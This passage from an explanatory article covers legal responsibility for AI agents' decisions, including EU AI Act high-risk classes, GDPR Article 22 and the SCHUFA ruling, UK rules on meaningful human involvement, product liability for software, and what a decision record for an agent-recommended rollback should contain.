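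Few agents in routine operations fall under these rules. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure.

| What the agent does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses failures at an online shop | Almost certainly not |
| Works as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure | Yes |
| Screens security alerts and does nothing else | Usually not, since the Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity |
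| Answers questions about returns, or reconciles a company's accounts | Not normally |
| Ranks job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness | Generally yes |
| Drafts replies to patients | Possibly, if it triages emergency patients or is part of a regulated medical device |

Large cloud providers are the difficult case, because cloud computing counts as critical digital infrastructure. The recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, such as fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An agent that rolls back faulty software probably isn't a safety component, although its mistakes could affect far more people than a fire alarm failure.

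The classification depends on both what a system is and how an organisation uses it. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks applicants. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated text of Article 25, under which a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. If the shop used its customer service agent to assess job applications, it would become the provider of a hiring system. The original developer would have to supply information on known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

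None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for the Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Once these articles apply, a company that breaches them can be fined, but neither article establishes who compensates a person harmed by a mistaken decision.

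### Decisions that people only appear to make

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan clearly counts as significant, but refusing a $30 refund probably doesn't. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, though in that case the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

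In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited companies' ability to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about the score it had given the lender. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the applicant could have been left without protection, since the lender might not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

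The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't automatically cover an agent's recommendation to staff within the same company. But its reasoning applies to some extent. If a bank's agent recommends refusals and staff accept nearly all of them, a court could well decide that the recommendation was the real decision.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act permits more automated decisions than the older rule did, but people can still challenge significant ones and ask for a human to intervene.

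The Act sets no minimum time or refusal rate, so companies have to judge what "meaningful" requires. An employee who sees only "refuse, 91% confidence" and has ten seconds per case is hardly involved meaningfully. A high rate of agreement with the AI proves little by itself. A company would do better to show that staff have the evidence, time and power to disagree, and that they catch errors planted to test them.

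### The developer's liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a developer can be liable as the manufacturer for harm from a defect even if nobody can show that it was careless. This kind of liability without blame makes Matthias's gap less serious in practice. The rules are due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, once each member state has written them into national law.

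The online shop can't claim under the directive. Only individuals can, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or loss of data that they don't use professionally. Lost sales aren't covered. The shop's claim against the developer would depend on their contract, which may well cap or exclude it.

Patients are in a stronger position. If a defective drafting product leaves out an urgent warning and a patient is harmed as a result, the patient may be able to claim compensation from the developer. The physician's approval of the draft would not reduce that claim, because under the directive a manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. The patient would still have to prove that the product was defective, and one bad draft may not be enough. The physician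 and the clinic could also be liable under ordinary medical negligence law.

### What a decision record needs

An investigator can't answer any of these questions from a log entry that reads "approved, 14:20". Each sense of responsibility requires more information. To work out causes, the investigator needs to know what the agent claimed and what changed as a result. To judge whether the engineer met their duty, the investigator needs to know what the engineer checked and what authority they had. An explanation has to come from a named person. A record of the checkout rollback might look like this.

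| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the agent claimed | The 14:00 deployment caused the failures, and a rollback will fix them. The agent ran no check on the credential |
| What the engineer checked | The time of the deployment, and that the previous version was healthy. Nothing on other causes |
| What changed | Checkout returned to the previous version. Payments were still failing at 14:32 |
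| Who decided | The on-call engineer, by name, at 14:20, four minutes after receiving the report |
| With what authority | The on-call policy allows one engineer to roll back checkout. The engineer could refuse or call a colleague |

A team that reads this can see that the engineer acted within the policy, confirmed what the report contained and did not look beyond it, and that the report listed no other possible cause. The sensible response would be to change the report or the policy, a conclusion the team would not have reached from the log entry alone.

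The record has to preserve the agent's output as the engineer saw it, along with the agent's version and the evidence displayed. If the team reruns the agent a month later, a newer model may give a better answer and make the approval look foolish. The entry on authority should also describe what the engineer could do in practice. The IAPP warns that many organisations treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A chart would show that the engineer was in charge of checkout, but not that six other requests were waiting.

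For decisions about people, the team should also record how much weight the employee gave the agent's recommendation. To show that the employee was meaningfully involved, the record needs more detail than "employee agreed", for example "Agent recommended refusal, employee read the bank statements and agreed because of two missed payments".

Software can fill in most of this record automatically. Only the entry on what the person checked needs their input. At 30 seconds each, 200 approvals a day would take 100 minutes, so a team could reasonably ask for that entry only for actions that need approval because a mistake would be severe. People can also write "checked the evidence" when they have not, especially if managers use the records to find someone to punish. A software log of which pages the engineer opened is more reliable, but the team should agree in advance how it will use the data.

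How long a company should keep records depends on how late a dispute can arise. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and without it the tribunal would have had to rely on the two sides' accounts. The ruling came fifteen months after that conversation. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum under the AI Act, could lose its own copy long before such a case was decided, unless it saved the conversation when the customer first complained.
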